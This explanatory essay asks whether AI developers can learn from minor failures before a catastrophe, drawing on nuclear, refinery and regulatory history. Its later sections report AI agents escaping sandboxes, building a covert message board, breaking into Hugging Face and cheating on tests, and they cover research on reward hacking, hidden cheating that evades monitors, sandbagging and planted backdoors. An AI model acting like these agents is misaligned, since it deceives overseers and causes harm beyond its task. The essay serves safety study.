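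Adding up these chances gives a rough accident rate. If a country's reactors had 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, analysts would expect about one such accident in 50,000 reactor-years. If they knew only that those 1,000 reactor-years had passed without an accident, they could use the rule of three to conclude just that the rate was below about one in 330 reactor-years.

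The chance of a large failure depends on whether the remaining barriers would fail together. Suppose two are left and each fails once in 100 times. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, but if they always fail together it is one in 100. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems that were meant to back each other up.

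AI developers could analyse their own incidents in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An analyst would treat the filters as failed and ask what else could have stopped an attacker. Other barriers might include outside vendors' vetting of contractors, the models' own refusals and the difficulty of laboratory work.

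A nuclear analyst can look up how often a type of pump fails to start, because plants have tested such pumps thousands of times, but an AI developer has no comparable figure for how often vetting fails to stop a determined terrorist. The 133 million exchanges wouldn't provide that figure even if all of them were innocent. Intent to build a weapon is a property of the person rather than the exchange, so the sample is 50,000 people, and the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one in 17,000 such people would try.

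### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies often answer doubts about any one safeguard by pointing out that they use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this answer depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the same conditions defeated them all.

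Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models: training on people's ratings, training on an AI system's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model draws the wrong general lesson from its safety training.

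Another promising combination in the comparison is AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two colluded. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a second system, but a model that had learned to deceive early in training might defeat it. According to the comparison, the only weakness the two techniques clearly share is that safety training might teach a model the wrong lessons. It is not yet known whether developers can combine them in a leading model.

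Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent about one technique, which builds up a capable system by having a person break hard tasks into easier ones. Their table shows no vulnerability to deception or collusion for this technique, but they write in their discussion that it may have some. They also left out monitoring and testing. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness also doesn't tell us how often they would fail together.

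Experiments with ordinary software suggest that separate safeguards fail together more often than expected. Engineers sometimes have different teams write their own versions of the same program, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any program to handle.

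Two filters with nothing in common can still miss the same requests if some requests are hard for both. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and each filter misses half of these at random and catches all the rest. Each filter then misses 1% of dangerous requests. A quarter of the hard requests get past both filters, which is one in 200 of all dangerous requests. A developer who assumed the filters failed independently would expect one in 10,000. An attacker who learned what made a request hard would get past both filters a quarter of the time.

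### A low risk that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used several kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claimed, for example, that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Littlewood and Strigini had examined this sort of argument for software companies. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models, that leaves about an 8% chance that the next one is bad. This figure shows how little a good track record proves without other evidence. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, because Anthropic also had tests of the new models. The company acknowledged that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

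Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

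The review was fairly brief, and METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have stopped the review's publication or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, again partly because of what those models could not do.

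If METR is right, the good record of the past few years can't show that the next models will be safe. If a catastrophe requires an ability that no earlier model had, there have been no relevant trials, so the rule of three gives no bound.

Establishing what models cannot do is also getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and found that METR would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

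### What survivors can infer from having survived

People's own historical record will never include a catastrophe that killed everyone. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who use past disasters to estimate the risk of extinction will therefore tend to underestimate it. "Anthropic" here means "relating to human observers", not the company.

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and giant asteroids hit half of them. The inhabitants survive on only one in ten of the planets hit, which leaves 50 inhabited planets that were hit and 500 that were not. About 9% of the planets still inhabited were hit, compared with 50% of the original planets. Astronomers who took their own planet's history at face value would usually conclude that impacts are much rarer than they are.

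Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that people could not discover such a catastrophe in their past but denies that this biases their estimates. He argues that life's long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, because life is less likely to last where they are common, and that this evidence cancels out the effect of the disasters missing from the record.

The cancellation is exact in a simple case. Suppose an astronomer thinks impacts strike either 50% of planets or 5%, and that observers survive on a tenth of the planets struck. She finds no trace of an impact on her own planet. If she takes her survival for granted, this finding had a probability of 91% at the high rate and 99.5% at the low rate, so it favours the low rate by a factor of only 1.1. But she was also more likely to be alive at the low rate, by 95.5% to 55%, a factor of 1.7. The two factors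 multiply to 1.9. Now suppose a visitor picks a planet at random, whether or not anyone is alive there, and finds no trace of an impact. The visitor would reach the same figure, because 95% of planets escape at the low rate and 50% at the high rate.

The calculation works only if people may treat their own existence as evidence. In a discussion of Thomas's paper, one reader asked how this fits with the usual explanation of why people live on a habitable planet when most planets are uninhabitable. That explanation takes their existence for granted, since nobody could have asked the question on an uninhabitable planet. Another reader thought the shadow could survive Thomas's objection, but only on a strange view of which observers a person should think they might have been.

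Even some who accept the anthropic shadow think its effect is limited. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's remaining habitable time by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

The dispute matters more for estimates of asteroid risk than of AI risk. Geologists have evidence of impacts going back billions of years, and it matters a great deal whether they can take it at face value. Highly capable AI models have existed for only a few years, so even if Thomas is right, the lack of an AI catastrophe in that time is weak evidence about future models.

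## Whether correcting mild failures also prevents severe ones

Whether fixing mild failures makes a severe one less likely depends on how the two are connected. A developer that has corrected a thousand small faults may or may not have removed the cause of a future catastrophe, and the developer can't tell which from the number of corrections.

### Three ways a mild failure can relate to a severe one

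A mild failure may be an early step towards a severe one, as getting into a house is a step towards stealing the jewels upstairs. If 60% of burglars come in by the back door, a perfect lock on it prevents at most 60% of thefts, and fewer if some of those burglars try a window instead. A patch that blocks an early step is therefore most useful when there is no other way to reach the severe failure.

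Mild and severe failures may also share a cause, even if neither leads to the other. An infection can cause a fever and, a week later, blood poisoning. An antibiotic that kills the bacteria ends the fever and prevents the blood poisoning. Aspirin brings down the fever but leaves the bacteria alive, and the patient may then see no reason to go to a doctor. Similarly, a patch to an AI system can remove the shared cause or only suppress the mild failure, and a developer who measures only the mild failure can't tell which the patch has done.

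Mild and severe failures may have unrelated causes. Handrails at a chemical plant keep people from falling down the stairs, but they don't keep the tanks from overflowing. They are still worth installing, and become dangerous only if managers see fewer injuries and conclude that the tanks must be safe too.

The argument for fixing AI systems after they fail depends on mild failures being early steps toward severe ones that developers can block, or on both having a common cause that developers can remove. Critics can accept that one of these conditions sometimes holds and still doubt that developers will know when.

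### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City refinery

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known claim that small and large accidents are related. Out of 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same worker, he wrote, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

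For some accidents, preventing the mild ones does prevent the severe ones. A worker who slips on an oily floor is usually unhurt, but sometimes gets a bruise and occasionally breaks a hip. The cause is the same each time and the severity depends on luck, so mopping up the oil prevents all three outcomes. But Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, and managers applied it to every accident on a site. Most of his "major" injuries were also not fatal, because he counted any injury that an employer had to report to an insurer as major.

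Later figures suggest that reducing minor injuries does not necessarily reduce deaths. Recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2009 and 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, while deaths from injuries at work stayed at about 3.5 per 100,000. Part of the difference may be that employers became less willing to record minor injuries. Another part is that most minor injuries could never have killed anyone. A study of seven large companies by the safety consultancy BST, published around 2011, found that only about a fifth of recorded injuries could easily have been fatal or life-changing. A company with that mix could halve its other injuries, and so report 40% fewer overall, without changing the chance of a death.

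In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting one of its units overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through a vent and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe.

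The refinery had also received relevant warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had let the liquid get abnormally high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. The same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents since 1994, several of which released flammable vapour near the ground. These were early steps in the sequence that killed 15 people, and BP could have interrupted it by replacing the vent with a flare, which burns off escaping gas.

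Texas City is therefore a poor argument against learning from mild failures in general. BP tracked minor injuries such as sprained ankles when it should have tracked problems with the tower. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it takes a drop in rude or inaccurate answers as a sign that its models are less likely to help start an epidemic. It would learn more from requests that got past its biology filters but caused no harm.

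### Training that reached beyond its examples

Unlike refinery managers, AI developers can train a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour and then test whether other kinds have also become less common. If they have, the training has probably changed something that these behaviours share.

A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research is among the best evidence that correcting mild failures can also prevent severe ones. The researchers trained o3 on rules against secretive behaviour. Across 26 sets of tests that differed from the training examples, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The rate for a smaller model, o4-mini, fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. An action counted as covert if the model secretly withheld or distorted relevant information, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test or hiding that it had broken a rule.

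The thirtyfold fall elsewhere shows that the training changed behavior beyond the examples it used. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted in them, which is closer to the faults that worry the critics.

The remaining 0.4% is still one covert action in 250 tests, and the researchers found more misbehaviour when they searched harder. They had chosen situations likely to provoke covert behaviour, so neither rate measures how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the trained models' greater awareness of being tested. The researchers used minor covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, and people disagree about whether training against them would stop a capable schemer.

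### Cheating that spread, and a repair that did not

A study that Anthropic published two months later describes a fix that only partly worked. The study was about reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward in training without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that are supposed to check its program. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then took real coding exercises from Claude's own training and trained the model on ones where those methods worked.

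The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. The same training produced both a fairly mild fault in coding exercises and a much more serious one.

Anthropic then applied standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have considered the problem solved.

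Other repairs worked better. Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that penalising the cheating during training prevented both the cheating and the wider misalignment, though the cheating in this experiment was blatant and easy to detect. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises also helped. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the misalignment came less from the cheating itself than from learning to cheat when it appeared to be forbidden.

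The OpenAI and Anthropic results are compatible. OpenAI's researchers trained a model on general principles, and it applied them in unfamiliar tests. Anthropic's safety training covered one kind of situation and had little effect on another. Both results support the idea that mild and severe misbehaviour can share a cause. They also show that developers must test behaviour a patch did not target to find out whether it addressed that cause.

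### When a penalty removes cheating and when it hides it

Training on people's ratings or penalising cheating can hide a fault instead of removing it. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, published a mathematical model of this in November 2026. He treats training as a form of selection, because an AI system tries many behaviours and repeats those that earn the most reward. If training penalises the cheating that a monitor catches, the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. Pesticides produce resistant insects in much the same way, by killing all but the hardiest.

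In the mathematical model, an agent faces some tasks it can solve honestly and some that it cannot. A completed task earns 1. Honest work costs 0.05 in effort, cheating costs 0.01, and hiding the cheating costs another 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating but only 10% of hidden cheating. Hochberg chose these numbers as an illustration. They give the following average payoffs:

| What the agent does | No patch | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus payment for honest reports |
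|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Works honestly on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Hides its cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Correctly reports an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Falsely reports a solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Without a patch, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. The penalty removes the reward for any cheating that the monitor detects, which lowers the reward for open cheating to 0.09. On solvable tasks, the penalty works as intended, because honest work now earns the most, at 0.95. On unsolvable tasks, however, honest work earns nothing, so hidden cheating becomes the most rewarded strategy, at 0.87.

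An agent that can't tell which tasks are solvable will cheat on more tasks. If it thinks a task has a 20% chance of being unsolvable, its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, for honest work and still 0.87 for hidden cheating. In this example, hidden cheating has the higher expected reward whenever the agent thinks a task has more than about an 8% chance of being unsolvable.

In Hochberg's simulation, 30% of tasks are unsolvable, and the share of all attempts that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, which would look like a great success to the developer. But the actual rate of cheating only falls from about a third of attempts to 30%. A second monitor, which isn't used in training and detects 60% of hidden cheating, flags 18% of attempts. The difference between the two monitors suggests that the fault is still there, but it would disappear if the agent's ways of evading the first monitor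 also worked on the second.

A harsher penalty is an inefficient remedy. Without one, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of hidden cheating on unsolvable tasks to remove the incentive for it. Otherwise, the penalty for each detected cheat would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward for a completed task. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

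Removing the reward works better. If the developer repairs the faulty test so that no form of cheating is rewarded, hiding the cheating only adds work. But developers can repair only the flaws they find, and they find them partly through the same monitors.

Rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that it can't do a task makes reporting more attractive than cheating. In the table, a correct report earns 1, compared with 0.87 for hidden cheating. The developer checks a fifth of these reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false, so claiming that a solvable task is unsolvable earns 0.80, less than the 0.95 for solving it. But an agent that thinks a task has between about an 8% and a 35% chance of being unsolvable still does best by cheating secretly, because honest work is too likely to fail and a report is too likely to be found false. Checking fewer reports would remove this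 incentive to cheat, but the agent would then give up on more tasks it could have solved.

The timing of the payment also matters. In Hochberg's simulations of a single small neural network, hidden cheating was still dominant at the end of half the runs when he introduced the payment together with the penalty. When he introduced the payment first, honest reporting prevailed in 98 of 100 runs.

Nobody has shown that the training of large language models follows these equations, and the most relevant data that Hochberg examined are mixed. He reanalysed 266 training runs in which other researchers had rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. Programs that passed the visible test but failed additional ones became less common as the penalty grew. Large gaps between visible and additional test results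 appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, 46 of 86 with the lightest penalty and 13 of 90 with the heaviest. Stronger penalties went with better behaviour in these runs, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the equations.

Low deception scores from the detector were still unreliable. In 75 of the 119 runs that received them, the programs did noticeably worse on the additional tests than on the visible one. Hochberg added a second check, which applied the same detector to the same text using a frozen copy of the original model. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 had the same gap in test performance. Such a gap doesn't prove deliberate cheating, but it shows that a low score from a monitor can't replace a test of what the model does.

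OpenAI already takes some of these precautions. It does not change training rewards when its misalignment monitors flag a behaviour, because it also worries that penalising flagged behaviour would teach models to evade the monitors. It is also expanding its grading systems to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It announced that change after an incident in which agents faced many tasks they could not solve.

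### The Hugging Face intrusion and the fixes before it

The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 came after two months of smaller violations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training several research models whose agents were, in many of the exercises, supposed to work separately and without internet access. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Agents later turned the store into a message board, and on May 26 one of them used the store to reach the internet.

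An internal team noticed some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using the message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Earlier that year, another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the events closely paralleled those in July. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only in September, after Reuters reported it.

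OpenAI's security team made the first repair in early July, after heavy use by the agents crashed the store. The team blocked one way of gaining extra access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know how the agents had been using the board. By July 8, agents had found a new way to reach the internet and built another board.

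Many of these agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software to find a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they had read how the public version was scored and concluded that they also had to show they had used the right method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the agents spent days trying to satisfy a rule that did not apply.

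The agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems, and from July 10 they broke into Hugging Face's servers using previously unknown flaws and login details that users had left exposed online. Hochberg, citing an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through the board and about 700 took part in the attack. A few refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical and that it would not join. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

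OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and responded on a much larger scale than it had in early July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It moved risky work into more isolated environments and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models used tools. Staff who received a serious alert were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

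OpenAI could have had some of this protection earlier. It was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the evaluations where the intrusion began. The company later estimated that the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

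### The September recurrence

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced these measures, another agent reached the internet without permission. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that it used the service that translates website names into numerical addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), adds that the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post. It first tried the search tool it was allowed to use, and when that failed, it looked for a way around its restrictions.

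Monitoring raised the alarm within about 15 minutes, and a person was looking into it three minutes later. The system that should have stopped the run automatically did not work, and for a time staff were unsure whether the run had stopped. Somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. Another monitor should have detected the unusual traffic, but OpenAI had left this training environment out of its coverage. Some earlier attempts to use the same route had not triggered alerts of the right severity.

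OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any other work in which they used tools. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training, even though the rewards in the old run already penalised escapes of this kind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also published guidelines for the safety documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing such training.

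The pause ended on October 1, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart later that month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new rules, under which the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The early July repair blocked one path to a severe failure and left others open. OpenAI removed the message board and the internet access, which had been early steps towards the intrusion, but the agents replaced both within days. The repair did not address the causes of this behaviour. The agents rarely gave up, they still had nearly 200 tasks that they could not solve, and training had already reinforced some of the same tactics.

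The August measures worked better, although they did not prevent a recurrence. In May and June, agents had misused the store for weeks before anyone with the authority to stop them understood what was happening. In September, people were investigating within minutes, and OpenAI reported a few unauthorised questions to a chatbot rather than another attack on a company. The task may partly explain the difference, since the September agent was looking for an author and had no reason to hack anything. The research firm Transluce said it had found evidence of another possible incident, in which an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's questions about this.

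On balance, the sequence supports the view that developers can learn from precursors if they recognise them. In June, OpenAI had all the information it needed to prevent the July intrusion, but no rule obliged anyone to act on it. The sequence also counts against relying on such learning for harms that must not happen even once. Two rounds of repair failed to stop agents from getting out, and the automatic stop failed the first time it was publicly known to have been needed. OpenAI could repair it afterwards because the agent had only asked a chatbot for help.

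### The argument that delaying failure makes it worse

Patches might do harm if they postpone a severe failure without preventing it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. The climber is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder not to give her any, because the chalk would let her climb higher, and when she falls she may die instead of breaking an ankle.

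Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Their argument assumes that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. It also assumes that the more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse the world can be expected to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, and AI grows more powerful in the meantime. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse, so they shouldn't provide safety measures. The three philosophers find this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up.

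The first premise is the easiest to question, but a modest improvement in safety isn't enough to reject it. Suppose that without a patch, a system is certain to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. With the patch, any disaster will come later, from a system that kills a million. The patch reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance of disaster below 1%. More generally, if a patch lets the potential damage grow a hundredfold, it must also make that damage more than a hundred times less likely.

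Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up at this rate. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, such as the person who writes the rules or the switch that cuts the power. Hitting a target also gets harder as it shrinks, while a powerful system can do damage without aiming at anything. Even if safety usually stays ahead, it may fall behind for a while by chance, and the later this happens, the more damage it does. These are good reasons to expect that safety will never be perfect, but they don't establish that a disaster is certain. If it isn't, the value of a given measure depends on how much it reduces the probability of disaster.

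A different objection is that the argument counts only the first disaster. In an example that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone can save the village but not the town or the city. Saving the village makes the first attack 15 times deadlier, because the town becomes the first target, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Similarly, preventing an early AI disaster might make the first one that happens larger without making later ones any worse.

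Cappelen and colleagues reply that later disasters may not be predetermined. The destruction of the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. Safety measures might also make AI look like a better investment, attracting more money and bringing the worst disaster sooner. The opposite effects are also possible. People who live through an early disaster may panic and adopt bad rules, or hand more power to AI systems in the hope of protection. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this case is complicated and needs a wider assessment of the consequences.

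One reply to this argument is that a larger first failure would teach people more than a small one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make each climb end in a worse fall, repeated climbs only add to the injuries. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks one sufficiently bad fall would end climbing for good. But that would be a terrible way to learn, and if nobody survived the fall, nobody could learn from it. Small failures can also teach people, if there is time between them. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, said after Robinson's resignation that aviation had learned its safety lessons through painful experience at a pace slow enough to allow it, and that AI does not have that luxury.

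Another approach is to make the fall less dangerous. A net below the climber limits her injuries without helping her climb, and the masks and offline backups discussed earlier similarly limit harm to society. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures like these, though they doubt that any could contain the worst disasters and worry that some would encourage faster development. They also describe handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab if she slips. They concede that these could be a great idea, because the expected injury could fall even as the height increases.

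In the story, the only choice is whether to hand over the chalk, but the climber could also come down. Similarly, developers and governments can limit how powerful AI becomes while they work on safety. The philosophers mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on computer hardware as possible implications of their argument. If AI stops becoming more powerful, delaying a failure no longer makes it worse.

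The argument therefore applies best to a patch that lets a developer continue without removing the cause of a severe failure. The penalty in Hochberg's example is such a patch. The monitor's reports improve while hidden cheating continues, so a developer who trusted them might build a more capable model with the same fault. OpenAI's August measures partly fit this description, because they let training resume on stronger models while the company was still working out why its agents looked for ways to escape. But they also included better monitoring, without which the September escape might have gone on for weeks, and rewards for agents that stop when a task is impossible, which could reduce the pressure to escape.

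## How to learn about a severe failure before it happens

Long before large AI models existed, governments had to regulate dangerous technologies without waiting for a disaster. In the 1970s, scientists feared that genetically altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic, and they wanted safety rules written before that could happen. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, examined how the United States had handled this risk and four others: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected to find that regulators had managed these risks poorly, but concluded that regulators had pieced together most of a sensible method without having planned one.

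### Precautions first, then tests

The method assumes that people will make mistakes with any complex new technology. Regulators begin with stricter precautions than they expect to need, to keep a mistake from becoming a disaster. They then test the worst cases and study small mishaps closely. As they learn more, they relax or tighten the precautions.

Genetic engineering came closest to this ideal. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, banned six classes of experiment. It allowed the rest only under containment matched to the risk, so that a dangerous organism would be unlikely to leave the laboratory or survive outside it. Researchers then ran worst-case experiments on the bacteria most laboratories used. The results were reassuring, and so was the record of thousands of ordinary experiments. The agency eventually lifted all the bans and most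 of the containment rules.

Morone and Woodhouse admit that this was the easiest of their five cases, because scientists could contain the hazard and test it in a laboratory. Nuclear engineers could test only parts of the hazard they faced. In the early 1950s they feared that boiling water would make a reactor hard to control, so they let water boil in small experimental reactors. The reactors did not become hard to control, and the industry went on to build reactors in which water boils. In July 1985 engineers in Idaho deliberately drained coolant from a small reactor to learn what radioactive material a serious accident would release. Melting down a full-sized reactor on purpose would have taught them too little to justify the risk, because a meltdown can take many courses and even several tests would show only a few. For threats to the whole atmosphere, nobody could run a realistic test.

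The book covers only accidents with civilian technologies, so it offers little guidance on terrorists or a system that resists correction. It also can't rule out that luck explains part of America's good record. Its method is still a better approach for AI than waiting for a catastrophe, and AI developers already use versions of most of its steps.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic followed a policy of this kind when it protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies specify when the company will test a model, typically during training, before release and afterwards. They require testers to draw out everything the model can do, and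 they set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are inadequate. The company can then act when a model becomes able to help with an attack, before anyone carries one out.

The threshold for starting work on safeguards has to be well below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous once it would score 60 points on some test. Scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests once a month, and the safeguards take three months to build. Testers may also underestimate the model by 10 points because they haven't found the best way to use it. The model could gain 5 points before the next test and 15 more while engineers build the safeguards. Allowing another 10 for the testers' error, the developer has to start building the safeguards when the measured score reaches 30.

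These figures are all hard to know. Progress might speed up, the safeguards might take longer than planned, and a model might do badly on purpose. Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has reached the threshold and whether their response is good enough, so the company that wants to release a model decides whether it can. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes internal councils that approve the response at Google DeepMind, and an advisory group at OpenAI that reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

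Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone has listed. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its new governance framework would cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are reasonable choices, but a reasonable list can omit the danger that matters, as happened with the ozone layer. The fluorocarbon gases used in spray cans were barely toxic, so they would have passed most tests that a careful chemist of the 1930s could have set. Nobody suspected that they harmed the atmosphere until they had been in use for decades, and scientists then found the danger through theory instead of a safety test. Developers who use thresholds therefore also need people to look for dangers their thresholds don't cover.

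### Failures made on purpose

AI researchers can do something like the Idaho reactor test by training a small or closely contained model to have a dangerous fault. They can then find out how the fault develops, whether their tests detect it and whether a repair removes it. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind, in which a model learned to cheat on coding exercises and then to sabotage safety work.

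In January 2024 Anthropic researchers described models they had trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the fault. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model against examples of its own bad behaviour, and it learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. The researchers thus learned, without anyone being harmed, that the usual repairs might fail if ordinary training produced such models. The experiments don't show that ordinary training does produce them.

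Planting a fault also lets researchers check their detection methods against a known answer. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to get high marks from an automated grader by exploiting the grader's biases, such as higher marks for recipes that include chocolate. It then asked four teams to find the fault. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. Outside inspectors who can only talk to a model may therefore miss a fault they would have found with better access.

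Such results apply most reliably to faults like the planted ones. If a method finds the fault in all of 20 test models, researchers can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 14% of similar faults. They can't extend that figure to faults that arise in other ways. A few months after the experiment with the dates, Anthropic found that a simple detector reading the models' internal activity could nearly always predict when they were about to misbehave. The researchers warned that a planted fault might be easier to detect than a natural one.

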